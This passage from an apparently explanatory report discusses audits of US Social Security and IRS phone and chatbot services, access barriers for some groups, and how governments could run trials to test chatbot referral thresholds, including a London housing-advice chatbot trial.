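The Social Security Administration replied in a press release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). The auditors did conclude that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved, and waits fell sharply on every measure. But Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reports that critics consider the figures misleading, and a correctly calculated average can still give people a poor idea of how long they will wait.

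### "Resolved or deflected" at the IRS

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offers live chat to people who owe tax or haven't filed a return. They reach it at the end of a session with a chatbot that gives preprogrammed answers. TIGTA, the inspector general that audits the IRS, examined this arrangement in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026).

After each live chat, the employee records how it ended. The option "resolved or deflected" is used both when the employee settled the taxpayer's question and when the employee sent the taxpayer to another part of the IRS. Sending someone to the collection service's own telephone line has a separate code and counts as unresolved. A taxpayer could therefore count as resolved or unresolved depending on which number the employee gave her, even if nobody answered when she called.

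TIGTA counted 635,684 chats from February 2023 to December 2024, of which employees marked 46% as resolved. In another 22%, people left before reaching an employee. The IRS excludes these chats from its analysis; without them, the resolution rate would be 58%. The number of people who left early rose from about 34,000 in 2023 to 103,000 in 2024.

All these figures are approximate, because the underlying data are poor. The system's reports contained about 22,600 more outcome codes than chats, since some employees chose several codes and others none. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allows only three. The IRS had credited chatbots with reducing telephone demand, but TIGTA found that the agency had never analysed their performance and couldn't support the claim. The IRS nevertheless made live chat permanent in June 2025.

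TIGTA also tested the chatbot and found 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions where it gave too little information or didn't recognise what the user had typed. The audit did not cover the agency's voice bots. The IRS agreed to all nine recommendations, including checks on its data and standards for judging whether chat works. TIGTA (2022) had already found that a related digital communication programme had no performance measures.

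People who did reach an employee may have fared better than the 46% suggests. FedScoop reports that TIGTA considered the live chat service good despite the weak data. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026) examined calls to two other IRS telephone lines over three months in 2025. Investigators listened to 200 recordings, and about a quarter of callers did not get good service, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. Poor service covers more than wrong answers, so this figure can't serve as q.

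The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, asked the agency to measure whether its bots resolve people's problems. The IRS replied that its surveys already ask whether the bot helped. In *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the Advocate objected that satisfaction surveys don't show why a contact failed. The IRS did not adopt the Advocate's recommendation to track the causes of disconnected calls. The Advocate also suggested inviting telephone callers to join a survey at the start of the call and taking their contact details, so that people who get cut off can still reply. This approach would suit chatbots well, because a chatbot that asks for permission at the start could later contact people who gave up.

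### Who is less likely to get through

An average can hide a group that rarely reaches staff. Suppose nine in ten people who need an adviser are comfortable online, and 65% of them reach one. If only 15% of the rest do, the overall figure is still 60%.

Neither the Canadian nor the Social Security audit breaks its results down by disability, language or digital skill. But both describe procedures that are likely harder for some people than others.

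One is the identity check. Before discussing an account, Canadian agents either ask about details such as past tax returns or send a code to the phone number on file. In the recorded calls, the questions took five minutes on average and the code took two. After nine minutes of questions, one agent said the check was "taking too long" for a 90-year-old caller who was struggling to find and remember the answers.

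Callers who fail the check can ask only general questions, which were the ones agents answered worst for individual taxes. A person with a poor memory or a new telephone number could therefore lose access to the most reliable part of the service. Someone calling about a parent who has died may also not know the answers or have the right telephone.

At the IRS, the options people chose in the chatbot determined whether they could prove their identity in the later live chat. Until March 2025, anyone who chose the wrong options could get only general information from the employee. Since then, the IRS has been testing a link to an online identity check that employees can send during the chat. This should help people who didn't understand the menu, provided they can complete the check.

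Callbacks are convenient for people who can answer the phone at any time of day. Social Security's system tries three times and then counts the call as abandoned. A cleaner who can't answer at work might miss all three attempts, and the system would count her call with those of people who hung up.

Improving access for one group can also reduce it for another. From July 2025, Social Security assigned about 1,000 local office employees a day to the national telephone line, and the average time to answer fell from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes in a month. On the days they answered calls, these employees did not serve people who came to the office, some of whom may have come because they can't manage by telephone. Managers told the auditors they had seen no major problems, but the auditors did not check this.

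A Canadian agency decided to give priority to callers who are locked out of its online portal. Once they regain access, they can help themselves, which frees agents for others. In the meantime, callers who have never used the portal wait behind them.

Priority can also help people who would otherwise struggle. The Canadian system moves callers from the three northern territories to the front of the queue, and the auditors' 17 calls with a northern area code met the 15-minute standard. The sample is small, but it suggests that a service can protect access for a chosen group even when its other queues are failing. A chatbot could pass on a note that someone needs an interpreter or can't use the website, and the telephone system could then move that person to the front of the queue too.

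### How to test a referral threshold

The audits describe what happened under one set of rules. To learn whether a different referral threshold would help more people, a department would need to test it against the current one. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, advises evaluators to consider random assignment first, because it is relatively easy to control who gets which version of a digital service.

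A trial of referral thresholds could have the chatbot estimate the chance that its answer to each question is wrong. Software would randomly assign each person to a lower or higher threshold and keep them there if they rephrased the question. The chatbot would always refer emergencies, which would be excluded from the trial. Two months later, researchers would contact people in both groups, including those the chatbot didn't refer, and ask for the facts of the case and what happened. Experts who didn't know which threshold applied would then judge whether each person got the right result.

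The choice between the two thresholds affects only questions with scores between them, which are 448 of the 10,000 in the earlier example. Suppose that 70% of the people who ask these questions get the right result if they stay with the chatbot and 78% if it refers them. If researchers compared everyone under one threshold with everyone under the other, they would have to follow up roughly 390,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (assuming that about 80% of all users get the right result). If they followed up only the people whose scores fell between the thresholds, they would need about 940, whom the service could find among some 21,000 questions.

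The comparison can't reveal missed referrals among cases that score below both thresholds, so the researchers would also need a random sample of those cases, like the one used for monitoring.

Researchers should count everyone the chatbot refers to staff, including people who never get through. If they dropped those who gave up in the queue, they would be comparing the most persistent people in one group with everyone in the other, and referral would look better than it is. They could report separately on people who reached an adviser, to show whether poor results came from the advice or the queue.

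Finding people afterwards would be the hardest part, because those who gave up are probably the least likely to answer a researcher's call. Records of claims and payments could fill some of the gaps where people have agreed to their use.

A small trial would also underestimate the effect on queues. A few hundred extra referrals make little difference to a national helpline, but a lower referral threshold for everyone could lengthen the wait for all callers. To measure this effect, a department could choose at random which of the two thresholds the whole service uses each week. The trial would need to run for many weeks and allow for tax deadlines and holidays.

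A department that can't randomise could use regression discontinuity, another option in the guidance. This method compares people just above a threshold with people just below it, who should be very similar in other ways. If the threshold is 0.15, researchers could compare people with scores of 0.14 and 0.16. The method works with a threshold already in use, but it measures the effect of referral only for people with scores close to 0.15.

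The guidance also advises designing evaluations to detect different effects on different groups, which takes many more people. If 5% of the 940 were disabled, the estimated effect of referral on those 47 or so people would have a margin of error of around plus or minus 25 percentage points. To get a useful estimate, a department would have to recruit disabled people in far greater proportion than their share of users.

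One of the guidance's examples, an evaluation of an imaginary government department's chatbot, would not detect missed referrals. The evaluation's main outcomes are user satisfaction and the number of calls to the helpline. The evaluators conclude that the chatbot helped because satisfaction rose and calls fell. Both could also happen if the chatbot confidently told people that they had no claim. The department also tests the accuracy of the answers, but that wouldn't reveal missed referrals either.

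### A randomised trial of a housing chatbot

A trial with real residents in London will come closer to measuring outcomes. Housing Helper is a chatbot that advises people at risk of homelessness in more than 100 languages. It draws on guidance from the government, Citizens Advice and the housing charity Shelter, and can draft letters to a landlord or the council. According to the Centre for Homelessness Impact's *AI chatbot to offer housing advice*, Southwark Council identifies residents who could benefit. Half of them, chosen at random, are offered the chatbot, and the other half get the usual services.

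The Cabinet Office's Evaluation Accelerator Fund funds the trial, which covers about 9,000 households, according to Arundel and Whelan's *Building Capacity for AI and Evaluation in Homelessness Prevention*. Recruitment was about to start in February 2026, and the researchers expect final results in spring 2027.

They will test whether offering the chatbot reduces the number of homelessness duties, which are the council's legal obligations to help people who are homeless or about to be. This is a much better test than satisfaction. But a council normally accepts such a duty only after someone asks for help, so the number could fall because the chatbot helped people keep their homes or because it left them thinking the council couldn't help. The number could also rise because people learned they had a right to help, which might be a good result.

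Some households offered the chatbot won't use it, so its effect on users may be hard to detect. Suppose the council would normally owe a duty to 5% of these households. With 4,500 households in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 3.7%. If only three in ten households used the chatbot, it would have to prevent nearly all the duties that the council would otherwise owe to users to produce a fall that large.

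The trial compares offering a chatbot with not offering one, so it won't show when the chatbot should refer people to staff. The researchers could learn something about that by interviewing a sample of people who used Housing Helper but never contacted the council. A housing adviser could then judge which of them had needed a caseworker.
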